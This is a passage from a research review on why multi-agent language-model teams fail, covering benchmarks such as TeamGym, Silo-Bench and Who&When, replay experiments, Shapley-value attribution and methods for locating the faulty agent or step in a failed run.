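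Some of the loss may come from formatting problems rather than from how well agents share facts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 96.7% of the MAUD problems alone but 3.3% as a team, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 73.3% as a team. Park and colleagues count a run as a failure if it ends without a valid final decision, so a formatting problem could cause a drop like Sonnet's.

The retrieval gap also has more than one cause. In the SARA experiment, Park and colleagues also gave members documents in addition to their facts, so nobody had to search. Success under a coordinator that questioned one member at a time still fell from 69.7% to 35.9%, so the extra text evidently did harm even when no retrieval was needed.

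For some models, TeamGym includes a fourth condition in which one model reads all the team's documents. Teams sometimes do better than this baseline. GPT-5.5 solved 36.7% of the FinDVer problems alone and 63.3% as a team, and on FinLongDocQA it solved 73.3% alone and 90.0% as a team. Dividing up a long reading job can apparently help more than having to communicate hurts. But the single model did better on SARA, solving 40.0% of problems to the team's 22.2%. The finance results also rest on only 30 problems per corpus.

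### Losing information without making a mistake

A protocol can lose information even if every agent reasons perfectly. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, prove this with a small model. Three hidden values b₁, b₂ and b₃ are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Alice sees b₁ and b₃, and Bob sees b₂. They must choose between two actions, and the probability that action 1 is correct is:

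p = 0.5 + 0.20b₁ + 0.15b₁b₂ + 0.10b₁b₂b₃

Suppose they take turns naming the action they favour. Alice speaks first, and her choice follows b₁. Bob now knows b₁ and adds his own value, but 0.15 is too small to outweigh 0.20, so he names the same action whatever b₂ is. Alice learns nothing from his reply and repeats her choice. When b₂ is −1 and b₃ is +1, which happens a quarter of the time, the terms add up to −0.05b₁ and the other action is better. Overall, the pair chooses the better action 70.0% of the time, compared with 72.5% for someone who sees all three values.

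If Alice and Bob exchange probabilities, the loss disappears. Alice says 0.70 or 0.30, Bob moves the number up or down by 0.15, and Alice can infer b₂ from the change. This works because b₁ shifts the odds by itself. In Chu and Shen's connector example, the agents learned nothing from exchanging probabilities because neither fact shifted the odds without the other.

Shi and colleagues then tried the same idea on a maze task from *The Collaboration Gap*, a 2025 paper by Davidson and colleagues. Two agents see different views of one maze and exchange messages before choosing an action. The "collaboration gap" is the failure of current agents to reliably combine such partial views into good joint decisions. Shi and colleagues found that asking language models to state probabilities was often no better than asking them to name actions, because the stated probabilities were biased. A statistical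 correction to those probabilities consistently improved the results. The amount of performance lost therefore depends on the form of the messages, how reliable they are, and which agent holds which fact.

### Silo-Bench and the relative cost of coordination

Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison in Silo-Bench, using problems that have exact answers. The benchmark has 30 tasks on three levels. At Level I, one agent can collect everyone's partial results, for example to find the largest number. At Level II, agents mostly need data from their neighbours, for example to compute a running total. At Level III, any agent may need data from any other, for example to sort a list. They ran each task with every combination of six team sizes from two to 100 agents, three ways of exchanging messages and three models, for a total of 1,620 runs.

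They measure the loss as a ratio:

Relative coordination cost = 1 − (team success rate ÷ single-agent success rate)

For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, a single agent scored 96.7% on the smallest Level I problems and teams of two scored 82.0%, a relative drop of 15%. At Level III, the same comparison was 80.0% against 41.0%, a relative drop of 49%. Level III teams of 50 agents scored zero.

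The amount of data grows with the team, so the single agent's score falls too. At Level I, it fell to 20.0% on the largest problems, where teams of 100 scored 10.0%. The teams therefore lost half of the single agent's score, but the difference was only ten percentage points. Measuring the loss as a ratio instead of a difference can also reverse a ranking. DeepSWE has the smallest communication gap in TeamGym in percentage points, but its teams lost 73% of the single model's success, compared with 20% for CUAD.

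Liu and colleagues identified the computation errors and early answers described above by applying rules to the logs, and two annotators reviewed a sample. An answer counts as a "premature submission" if the agent submits it before hearing from the minimum number of teammates the task requires. A third rule records a "consensus failure" when the agents submit more than one answer.

The published counts cover about 301 runs, far fewer than 1,620. Of the runs counted, 153 succeeded and 90 had a consensus failure. The overlaps between the three classes are consistent only if at least five successful runs also have a failure label, perhaps because an agent answered early and happened to be right. Consensus failure describes a symptom without identifying its cause. In one run, 97 of 100 agents answered 1182, one answered 1176 and another 1167. The two outliers could have missed some data or added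 it incorrectly.

Liu and colleagues conclude that agents communicate competently and fail mainly at integrating the information they receive. They base this partly on a "partial correctness" score. At Level I, DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 88.0% on this score but only 62.0% on success, and they take the gap to mean that the agents had nearly all the information but could not put it together.

The score alone cannot distinguish missing information from mistakes in processing it. At Level I, it is the share of agents whose answers fall within a tolerance of the truth. An agent that averages 99 of 100 batches of numbers will often land close to the right average, so a near miss can result from either missing data or bad arithmetic. At Level III, the score is the length of the longest correctly ordered part of the answer, relative to the full length. Large teams scored between 8% and 16% at this level,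 but an agent that received only 16% of the numbers and sorted them perfectly would apparently also score 16%.

The computation errors are better evidence, since the rule checks that the data arrived. But premature submissions, in which an agent submitted before collecting what it needed, were more common. Some computation errors may also have little to do with teamwork, since the single agent often failed even though it had all the data.

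### Why one informed model is not an upper bound

Liu and colleagues call the single-agent score an upper bound for the team. A team cannot know more than a model that has all the information, but it could still score higher if discussion helps it use that information better.

The clearest evidence comes from hidden-profile tasks, which psychologists devised in the 1980s to study groups of people. In these tasks, the facts everyone knows favour a wrong option, and the private facts reveal the right one once the group pools them. For example, three agents might choose between two apartments, where the shared facts favour A but the private facts together make B the better choice. Lucky guesses are much less of a problem than with yes-or-no questions, because a team that ignores the private facts will usually pick the wrong answer.

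HiddenBench, which Li, Naito and Shirado introduced in 2025, contains 65 such tasks. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) give results for 15 models in *Consilience*. Teams were right 8.3% of the time before any discussion and 28.5% after taking turns to speak. When every agent received all the facts and voted without discussion, teams were right 73.1% of the time. Having to communicate the facts therefore lowers accuracy by about 45 percentage points.

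Babu and colleagues then added a controller to the teams whose facts were divided among the agents. After each message, every agent reports how likely it thinks each answer is. The controller looks for disagreement, repetition and premature agreement, and picks one of four steps: challenge the leading answer, clarify a disagreement, ask for new evidence, or bring in an agent that has said little. The controller supplies no facts and does not answer the question itself.

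With the best controller for each model, these teams matched or beat the fully informed agents for 11 of 12 models. Judging from the scores, the teams and the fully informed agents appear to have been tested on different numbers of tasks. A second set of results, without the statistical filter that Babu and colleagues put on the controller's choices, seems to use the same tasks throughout and is, if anything, stronger. In that set, a controller with fixed rules averaged 84.3% and beat the fully informed agents for 14 of 15 models.

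The fully informed agents voted immediately, while the teams had several rounds to reason, so the comparison changes the amount of reasoning as well as the distribution of facts. Weaker models gained the most. Qwen3-4B rose from 36.9% with full information to 82.6% with the rule-based controller, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro had little room to improve and rose from 95.4% to 100%. On a set of travel-planning problems that Babu and colleagues generated, even teams without a controller scored higher than fully informed agents, 49.8% to 36.6%, which would make the communication gap minus 13 points.

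A fairer baseline would let fully informed agents talk too. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) includes such a control, in which all four members of a team receive the same expert information. If that team does as well as a lone expert, discussion itself barely reduces performance, and losses in the other teams must come from the uneven spread of knowledge.

The main experiments by Pappu and colleagues show one way in which uneven knowledge hurts performance. In some of them, one member had all the expert information for a task, such as ranking 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon. The team did worse than this expert even when the researchers told the other members who the expert was. The others only had to accept the expert's ranking, without combining scattered facts, but they tended to average the expert's view with their own.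 The models in these ranking tasks were Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, so newer models may defer more readily.

### What a gap cannot show about a failed run

The difference between two conditions' averages is weak evidence about any one run. In TeamGym, the single model solved 63.4% of the problems on average, and the team with the same facts failed on 59.5%. If the single model solved every problem that the team solved, about 38% of the team's failures were on problems the single model could solve. If the overlap was smaller, that share was higher and could be as much as 100%. Matching the results problem by problem would narrow the range, but a model that succeeds alone on one attempt may still fail on the next.

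The gap also doesn't show whether the messages were poor or the acting agent used them poorly. One remedy is to score the messages directly, without an acting agent. In *PerspectiveGap*, Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave 33 models a set of shuffled facts and a list of agents, and asked which facts each agent needs. They also asked the models to write each agent's instructions, which a fixed program checked for missing and superfluous facts. GPT-5.5 got everything right in 62.0% of cases across the two tasks, and the average was 17.2%. These failures are clearly the writer's, but some would do no harm in practice, since an agent can often ignore a superfluous fact. Finding out which failures matter requires testing an acting agent with the messages held fixed. Park and colleagues ran experiments of that kind on TeamGym's transcripts.

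## What does replaying a run with one part changed show?

A replay can test either the acting agent or the messages it receives. To test the agent, the researcher keeps the messages from a recorded run unchanged and has another model make the decision. To test the messages, the researcher edits them and keeps the same decision maker.

### Editing what the decision maker reads

Park and colleagues started from 474 recorded TeamGym runs on 79 problems. Each team member held one fact, and a separate decision maker read the whole transcript. The members were copies of one of two open-weight Qwen3 models. They spoke in a fixed order, chose the next speaker themselves, or all answered at once without seeing each other's messages. GPT-5.5 labelled the sentences in each transcript, and Park and colleagues edited the runs in which members could read earlier messages in two ways.

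One edit tested "correct synthesis", where a member draws a correct inference by combining information. The decision maker received a list of the facts that members had stated accurately, either alone or with the members' correct inferences added. Park and colleagues left out any sentence that directly gave the final answer. The other edit tested "error uptake", where a member builds on a mistake in an earlier message. They deleted the sentences that built on the mistake but kept the mistake.

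The table gives success rates in per cent and gains in percentage points.

| Team members | Decision maker | Facts only | Facts and inferences | Gain from inferences | Gain from removing error uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B | 54.4 | 69.0 | 14.6 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | GPT-5.5 | 69.6 | 75.3 | 5.7 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B | 60.1 | 77.8 | 17.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | GPT-5.5 | 78.5 | 86.7 | 8.2 | 7.6 |

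All the gains are statistically significant except the two from removing error uptake with Qwen3-32B members.

The inferences add no new facts. If a decision maker fails with a plain list of all the facts it needs but succeeds when it also gets the inferences, the problem was its reasoning, so this is an execution failure. Good messages can therefore hide weak reasoning in the agent that acts on them. The labels are somewhat loose, though, because some of the inferences combine a single fact with the answer options, which every agent could see.

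A third edit had a much larger effect. Park and colleagues took 44 of the SARA tax problems and gave all the facts to two members and none to the other four to ten. In one condition, the uninformed members received source documents and together wrote about 1,400 tokens per transcript, compared with about 200 from the two informed members. The decision maker succeeded in 21.2% of these runs. When Park and colleagues deleted the uninformed members' messages and regenerated only the decision, success rose to 68.9%. Without the documents, the same deletion made almost no difference (69.9% before and 68.9% after).

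These were not necessarily communication failures, even though changing the messages fixed them. The informed members' messages were the same in both versions, and they were usually enough for the decision maker to get the right answer. If the other messages were merely long and irrelevant, a competent reader would have ignored them, so the failure was one of execution. If they contradicted the facts, even a good reader might not have known whom to believe, so the failure may have been one of communication. Park and colleagues did not separate these possibilities, but giving the full transcripts to a stronger decision maker would help to distinguish them.

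A replay can also start earlier in the conversation. On 59 finance problems, Park and colleagues studied teams in which a coordinator questioned one member at a time and a single member held all but one of the facts. The coordinator nearly always called on the right members, but its questions were often too narrow. In the replay, they kept the order of speakers, replaced each question with "It is your turn to contribute", and regenerated the replies and the decision. Success rose from 37.3% to 64.1%. When they instead kept the original question and added a list of the topics the member knew about, success rose to 50.6%.

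In one of these problems, the coordinator asked a member about recognizing certain fees, but the member held five relevant facts. In each of three replays with the original question, the member shared two of the five and the team failed. With the list of topics, the member shared all five and the team always succeeded.

The early answers in Silo-Bench lacked this evidence, so nobody knew whether the other agents would have replied. Here the member had the facts and gave them when asked. The coordinator is also the acting agent in these teams, so by the same reasoning as before, much of the blame falls on it even though the facts never reached the transcript.

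### Replacing only the decision maker

With a Qwen3 model making the decision, teams did better when members could see earlier messages than when they all answered at once. Park and colleagues then gave the same transcripts to GPT-5.5, and the ranking reversed, with answering all at once having the highest success rate.

A plausible explanation is that GPT-5.5 can combine the facts itself, so it gains less from members who do this for it. This fits the table above, where the gain from inferences falls by more than half when GPT-5.5 decides. Members who answer at once also can't copy each other's mistakes, although Park and colleagues found that copying had too small an effect to explain the ranking by itself.

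A ranking of communication methods therefore partly reflects how well they suit one decision maker. The same may be true of rankings of speakers. In CRAFT, for instance, some of the Directors that scored badly might have scored higher with a stronger Builder than GPT-4o-mini.

### Swapping conversations and decision makers

Park and colleagues also used replay to find out why training had improved a team. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, to play every member of a team that had no coordinator. Each speaker either chose the next speaker or ended the conversation and made the team's decision. The reward depended only on the quality of that decision, so the training could have improved the conversation, the decision-making or both.

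To separate the two, they took 40 problems that both the original and the trained team had finished, and had each model make the final decision from each team's conversation. The table gives an LLM grader's mean scores out of 100.

| | Original model decides | Trained model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Original team's conversation | 50.03 | 49.40 |
| Trained team's conversation | 56.55 | 56.78 |

Switching to the trained team's conversation adds 6.52 points when the original model decides and 7.38 when the trained model does, an average of 6.95. Switching to the trained model for the decision changes the score by −0.63 points with the original conversation and +0.23 with the trained team's, an average of −0.20. The two averages add up to the whole gain of 6.75 points, so the gain comes from the conversation.

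"Conversation" is used broadly here to include who spoke, when the team stopped, which member made the decision, and which fact that member held. The swap also leaves out problems that only one of the teams finished, so it can't detect a benefit from finishing more often.

In a further check, GPT-5.5 received every transcript, including those from unfinished runs. On the FinDVer problems, the trained team's transcripts scored 12.6 points higher, and the share of the needed facts that appeared in them rose by 15.9 points. On FinLongDocQA problems held back from training, neither change was distinguishable from zero, although the trained team's own scores had risen there too. At least some of the rise in the team's own scores on those problems may have come from reaching a decision more often.

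### A robot that receives better instructions

The same logic works when a person gives instructions to a robot. Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, tested vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They kept the model fixed and varied the instructions for 120 simulated tasks, such as putting a banana in a bowl, and ran each task ten times with each instruction. These were new runs rather than strict replays, but the comparison has the same form.

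They call the loss from incomplete or indirect instructions the "information gap". The table shows it for π0.5, the strongest of the three models, on all 120 tasks.

| Instruction | Success (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Every action, object and destination named | 38.0 | – |
| Objects or places described by the scene ("the bin on the left") | 35.2 | 2.8 |
| Result in place of the action ("the banana should be in the bowl") | 33.5 | 4.5 |
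| References to objects or places omitted | 26.9 | 11.1 |
| Only the purpose ("I want to clear the table") | 22.8 | 15.2 |

On tasks with several steps, the success rate was 23.5% with a complete list of commands and 13.1% with a collective instruction such as "put all the fruit in the bowl". People tend to write collective instructions. When Xu and Wu asked 50 people to describe tasks in their own words, the descriptions averaged only 15.8 words for tasks with three or more steps, compared with 9.1 for a single step.

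Even with complete instructions, π0.5 failed most of the time. To study this remaining "execution gap", Xu and Wu kept the list of commands the same and changed how the robot received it. Giving the commands one at a time raised success for all three models, most of all for π0-FAST, which rose from 8.2% to 19.5%. Returning the arm to its starting position between commands added another 11.8 points for π0.5 and 5.8 for Cosmos3-Edge, probably because few of their training examples began from other positions. However, the simulator acted as an oracle that detected when each step was complete and sent the next command, so the robot also had help tracking its progress.

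Xu and Wu divide the gaps differently from the definitions used here. "Put all the fruit in the bowl" is a good instruction for anyone who can see the fruit, so a robot that can't break it into steps has an execution failure by our definitions, although Xu and Wu count the loss as part of the information gap. Omitting the destination is a communication failure, because no listener could be sure where the object should go.

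### Editing a failed run to test a suspicion

The experiments described so far compare averages over many runs, but a developer with one failed run usually wants to know what went wrong in that run. Two systems from 2025 try to find out by changing a suspicious step and rerunning everything after it.

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests suspected causes of failure in teams where an orchestrator plans the job and instructs other agents. It splits the log wherever the orchestrator made a new plan, because each attempt may have failed for a different reason. For each attempt, a language model names a suspect step and proposes an edit to the plan or to an instruction. DoVer then restores the run up to that point, applies the edit and lets the agents continue. Success supports the suspicion, while another failure counts against it if the agents carried out the edit faithfully.

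DoVer turned 18% of failed attempts into successes on tasks from AssistantBench and 28% on tasks from GAIA, two sets of problems for AI assistants. It turned 49% into successes on mathematics problems with a different agent framework. DoVer confirmed or refuted between 30% and 60% of the suspicions.

If a run succeeds after an edit, the edit was enough to fix it, but the edited agent was not necessarily at fault. Ma and colleagues describe an orchestrator that told a web-browsing agent to click on a control that did not exist. The browsing agent didn't report the problem and clicked on something unrelated. A better instruction might have fixed that run, and so might a browsing agent that reported the missing control. Their method, DoVer, edits only the orchestrator's plans and messages, so it can test only the first possibility. Ma and colleagues also found that several edits could each repair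 the same failure, which is why they measure repairs instead of trying to identify a single cause.

The second system, *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), does identify a "decisive error", the earliest step whose correction leads to success. A language model receives the failed run and the correct solution. It goes through the steps in order, proposes a small correction to each without revealing the whole answer, and reruns everything that follows. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also damaged one step of a successful run and kept the result if the run then failed. This produced more than 2,000 labelled failures, which they used to train a smaller model to find errors by reading the run.

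The injected faults probably give more reliable labels, because the experimenters know what they broke. The labels from corrected runs have two weaknesses. First, a rerun can succeed by luck. Suppose a rerun succeeds 10% of the time regardless of the correction. Over ten steps, the chance that at least one rerun succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and the procedure as Zhang and colleagues describe it stops at the first success. Second, the labels are biased towards early steps, because a model that knows the solution can add a detail near the start that helps the team avoid a later mistake. Since agents usually send information before the agents that depend on it act, this would tend to shift blame from execution to communication.

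In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) has the same model redo a step's decision several times, instead of correcting it, and measures how often the run still ends badly. Early steps are a problem here too, because redoing step 2 also redoes every later step. If step 5 caused the failure, it may come out differently this time, and step 2 will seem to have had an effect. Shah therefore blames the latest step where redoing the decision still clearly changes the outcome. In an example where a support agent gives an improper refund, that step is the decision to refund rather than the tool call that carries it out.

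AgenTracer and Shah's program could easily identify different agents as the cause of the same failed run. AgenTracer looks for the first point at which better advice would have made the run succeed, while Shah's program looks for the last point at which the agents might have succeeded by themselves. Redoing a decision also can't reveal a mistake the model makes every time, because the new attempts will all contain it.

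### When the shares of blame do not add up

Replays often change one side at a time, which can be misleading when both sides are at fault. Suppose a team succeeds 20% of the time. Better messages alone raise that to 30%, as does a better acting agent alone, but both together raise it to 90%.

Making one repair at a time raises the score by 10 points in each case, which suggests that the two sides account for 20 points in total, but making both repairs raises it by 70. In the fully repaired team, undoing either repair lowers the score by 60 points, which suggests a total of 120, more than the 70 gained by making both.

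The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the gain by averaging over the possible orders:

- If the messages come first, repairing them adds 30 − 20 = 10 points.
- If the acting agent comes first, repairing the messages afterwards adds 90 − 30 = 60 points.
- The average is (10 + 60) ÷ 2 = 35 points.

The figures for the acting agent are the same, so it also gets 35 points, and the two shares add up to 70.

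Shah tested this method on a simulated run that was known to end badly only if two particular steps both went wrong. The method estimated the two steps' shares at 0.44 and 0.45, against a true total of 0.91. Testing one step at a time gives no stable answer here. Each step looks fully responsible if the other stays wrong, but seems to matter little if the program redoes the other as well.

Teams with equal shares can still be in very different situations. The three invented teams in this table each have a share of 35 points for the messages and 35 for the acting agent.

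| Team | No repair | Better messages | Better acting agent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both repairs needed | 20% | 30% | 30% | 90% |
| Repairs work independently | 20% | 55% | 55% | 90% |
| Either repair is enough | 20% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A single repair would help the last team but do little for the first, so it is better to publish all four success rates than only the shares.

TeamGym's results with Qwen3-32B members lie between the second and third of these cases. Adding the members' inferences raised success by 14.6 points when Qwen3-32B made the decision but by only 5.7 when GPT-5.5 did. Replacing Qwen3-32B with GPT-5.5 as the decision maker raised success by 15.2 points without the inferences and 6.3 with them. Averaging the two gains from each change gives Shapley shares of about 10.2 points for the inferences and 10.8 for the decision maker. The two changes partly substitute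 for each other, so neither share is a fixed property of the messages or the model.

### What can go wrong in a replay

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so one changed outcome is weak evidence that the edit mattered. An experiment needs about 290 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between success rates of 20% and 30%. Repeating the run without any edit is a good control. When Park and colleagues did this for the tax problems, success rose by only 0.3 points without the documents and fell by only 1.3 points with them.

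The program may also fail to restore the run correctly. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a software environment whose tools sometimes fail at random. They compared restored copies with the original run, using a fixed script of actions instead of a language model. The copies diverged from the original in 9 of the 24 states when the tool failure rate was 5%, and in 20 when it was 20%. The copies always matched each other, so comparing them with each other would not have revealed the problem. The saved files had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring that position removed every difference. None of the divergences changed the final score, and nobody has measured how much such errors affect real agents. Still, Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no reported measurement of how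 closely replays match the original run for DoVer, Shah's program or several similar methods.

An edit can create a situation that would never occur. If a researcher rewrites the log so that the builder always placed the right blocks but leaves the wrong ones on the board, the builder's history will not match what it sees. Moving a message to a different sender can also change how a model responds to it, even if the wording stays the same. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which a model's own wrong claim was repeated word for word as a message from a user, a tool or memory. The model explicitly corrected the claim between 23 and 93 percentage points more often than when it appeared as the model's own.

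The parts of a run that are kept frozen can't adapt to the change. When Park and colleagues replaced the coordinator's questions, they kept the original order of speakers, though a real coordinator might have called on someone else after getting fuller answers. *EDGE* (Hou, Pitre and colleagues, 2026) repairs one error in a trace and keeps all the tool outputs the same to see whether later errors disappear. This isolates the error's effect on the agent's reasoning, but the repaired agent gets the old results even if it would have searched for something else. Freezing more of the run isolates the effect of one part better, but predicts less accurately what would happen if a developer fixed that part.

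The amount of computation depends on where the replay starts. Regenerating a final decision takes one model call, while changing an early message may mean rerunning the whole team. Park and colleagues' tests of the coordinator's questions took 2,832 runs for 59 problems. Testing every combination of repairs takes four conditions for two parts but 1,024 for ten, so Shah's program estimates the shares from a random sample of the orders in which the repairs can be made. Some runs can't be repeated safely. A real agent that replays a refund may pay it twice, so Shah used simulated tools.

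## How well can fault be assigned from the transcript alone?

Replaying a failed run requires a system that still works, but often only the log is left. A person or a language model then has to read the log and name the agent, the step or the kind of error responsible. Most of the research is about identifying the agent or the step, which is only part of telling communication failures from execution failures.

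### The decisive error

The usual target is the decisive error that AgenTracer looks for, the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define it for teams in which one agent acts at each step. Let τ be a recorded run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a mistake that agent i made at step t, replace it with a correct action, keep the earlier steps and let the later ones adjust. Call the new run τ(i,t). The mistake is decisive if:

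Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0

If several mistakes meet this condition, the one with the smallest t counts.

In the block example, this rule agrees with the definitions of communication and execution failure used here. When the message is vague, the builder could also have saved the run by guessing correctly, but the message came earlier, so the decisive error is the speaker's.

The rule and the definitions sometimes lead to different verdicts. Suppose the speaker names the wrong colour and corrects itself in the next message, but the builder ignores the correction. The run would have succeeded if the first message had been correct, so under the rule the decisive error is the speaker's. But the messages together were sufficient, so under the definitions this is an execution failure.

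The definition also doesn't cover runs with two independent mistakes where correcting either one alone would not fix the run. For these, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) chooses the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. The definition is also ambiguous about what happens after the corrected step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues write that later steps are adjusted "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this would repair every later mistake too, so even a harmless slip at the start would count as decisive. Later studies usually assume that the agents carry on from the corrected step.

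Researchers score an attribution method by agent-level accuracy, the share of runs in which it names the right agent, and step-level accuracy, the share in which it names the exact step. If an agent acts at steps 3, 6 and 9 and its decisive error is at step 6, a grader that answers "step 3" has the right agent but the wrong step. Some studies also accept answers within a few steps of the right one.

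### Results on Who&When

Zhang, Yin and colleagues built Who&When, the first benchmark for this task. It has 184 annotated failures from 127 systems answering questions from GAIA and AssistantBench. A program called CaptainAgent assembled most of the teams automatically for individual questions. The remaining 58 logs are much longer, up to 130 steps, and come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system in which an orchestrator directs four specialist agents.

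Three experts took about 84 hours to label the failures, or 27 minutes per log. Each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. When they voted on each other's uncertain cases, they disagreed between 9% and 50% of the time, depending on the pair. They then discussed each case until everyone agreed. They judged what a correction would have done by reading the log, without rerunning anything.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested three ways of using language models to find the error in the logs: giving the model the whole log at once, showing it one step at a time until the model reported a mistake, and repeatedly asking which half contained the error. The best scores were 53.5% for identifying the agent at fault and 14.2% for identifying the step. On the Magentic-One logs, no method identified more than 8.8% of the steps.

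Results have improved greatly since then. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) has a model trace how information passed from step to step, pick up to four possible causes, and judge which correction would have prevented the failure. The model judges this from the log, without replaying the run. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simply prompts newer models. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the random and single-prompt baselines taken from Liao and colleagues.

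| Method | Agent, automatic teams | Step, automatic teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| Whole log in one prompt | 59.5 | 15.9 | 48.3 | 5.2 |
| Liao and colleagues, with GPT-4o | 66.7 | 50.0 | 74.1 | 32.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted | 65.1 | 52.4 | 67.9 | 35.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted | 61.9 | 46.0 | 78.6 | 39.3 |
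| Claude Opus 5, prompted | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |

Prompting a 2026 model works about as well as an elaborate method built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The comparison is rough because the percentages from Zheng and colleagues are consistent with test sets of only 63 and 28 runs. With 28 runs, a score of 39.3% is compatible with a true value from about 24% to 58%. Even so, the best graders miss the faulty step in about half of short logs and more than half of long ones.

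Small models trained for the task can do better than large prompted ones. *StepFinder* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) converts each step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and trains a small network to score the steps. On the automatic teams, the network located 4.8 percentage points more of the errors than the best competing method tested, and on Magentic-One it located 10.4 points more. On TracerTraj, the collection of labelled failures behind AgenTracer, the model trained in *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) found 63.3% of the faulty steps, compared with 32.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 23.3% for Gemini-3.1-Flash.

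Some of this advantage may come from learning biases in the labels. For example, AgenTracer's correction procedure favours early steps, and a trained model can use this bias to improve its score without learning what causes failures. StepFinder's scores also include an adjustment for a step's position in the run.

### What a fuller trace adds

The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it read. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 184 logs and concluded that developers could not reliably assign blame in at least 21% of them. They then built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and the single-agent coding system SWE-agent. Each trace includes every step's full input, the tool logs, and metadata such as the agents' instructions and the system's design.

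The main grader is a language-model agent that can search the trace. The table gives its accuracy in per cent with parts of the trace removed.

| What the grader can read | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66 | 30 |
| No metadata | 57 | 23 |
| No inputs | 56 | 19 |
| Neither | 54 | 17 |

In this experiment, letting the grader rerun the system from a suspected step raised step-level accuracy by only three more points, to 33.3%, a far smaller gain than better records produced.

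The inputs matter even more for telling communication failures from execution failures. If a log shows only outputs, a reader can see that the builder chose the wrong block, but not whether the speaker's message was in the builder's context then. The reader also can't see the plan the speaker was looking at, so a message that leaves out half of it may look complete.

TraceElephant also assigns blame differently. If one agent invents a fact and a later agent whose job is to check facts misses it, Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the run could still have been saved until then. Cemri and colleagues would instead blame the origin of the error. Under the earliest-step rule in Who&When, the blame would usually fall there too, so the same answer about the same run could be right on either TraceElephant or Who&When and wrong on the other.

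### Information that does not reach the answer

Zheng and colleagues asked whether models fail at this task because they lack the necessary information or because they don't use it when they answer. They studied seven small open-weight models with a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activations. The probe scores each step in a log by computing a weighted sum of the activations at that step's last token, then picks the step with the highest score.

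The probes were much more accurate than the models' own answers. On logs from the automatic teams, Qwen 7B named the right step 11% to 14% of the time, depending on the prompt, which is worse than random guessing. A probe on the same model was right 47.6% of the time. Zheng and colleagues call this difference a "knows-but-won't-say gap".

They then tried to close the gap with a method called grafting. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, has many attention heads, each of which draws more on some parts of the text than others. Zheng and colleagues looked for "locator" heads that concentrate on the failing step and "writer" heads that strongly influence the answer. While the model was answering, they took a vote among the locator heads and added the winning step to the signal in the writer heads. This raised Qwen 7B's accuracy to 30.2% on the automatic teams and 10.7% on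 Magentic-One.

The grafting results are good evidence that the models contain some unused information. The size of the gap between the probes and the prompted models is harder to interpret, because only the probes learned from labelled examples. A probe can learn what the annotators tended to mark without uncovering a judgement the model had already made. The best prompted proprietary models also scored higher than any of the probes, so the gap may be mainly a problem of small models. Only the companies can run the same test on those larger models, because it requires access to their activations.

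### When experts name different steps

All of these accuracies depend on each failure having one right answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that there often isn't one. In one of its examples, an agent tries to solve a problem by writing code. An analyst who thinks the team should have searched the web first will blame that step, but one who considers code a reasonable start will blame a later step.

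To build the benchmark MP-Bench, In and colleagues hired three experts through interviews and trial tasks and gave them 289 logs from the same two agent systems as in Who&When. Each expert worked alone and judged every step, giving a reason and describing what the agent should have done. The experts disagreed about which steps caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases. In and colleagues kept these disagreements and ranked each step by its consensus rate, the share of experts who marked it. A developer would start with the steps that all three marked.

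They also found that language models, when sampled several times, named many of the steps the experts had marked and gave similar reasons. They concluded that the poor results on Who&When come from its assumption of a single culprit rather than from weak models. The disagreement among experts partly supports this, since some of the models' "wrong" answers must have been defensible. But a model will match more often when it gets several guesses and several answers are accepted, even if it is no better at finding faults. Scores on Who&When have also risen greatly since 2025 with the same labels, which suggests that the early models were worse at the task.

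Some of the disagreement would disappear if the experts had to use the same standard. The two analysts in the example agree on what happened but disagree about what a competent agent would have done. For communication failures, the standard is a competent reader, which a researcher can specify in advance.

### Why the name of an agent is not enough

Even a perfect score on Who&When would not show that a grader can tell communication failures from execution failures. Suppose a grader correctly names the orchestrator as the agent at fault in a Magentic-One run. The orchestrator both instructs the other agents and acts on their reports, so it may have left a requirement out of its instructions, which is a communication failure, or drawn the wrong conclusion from good reports, which is an execution failure.

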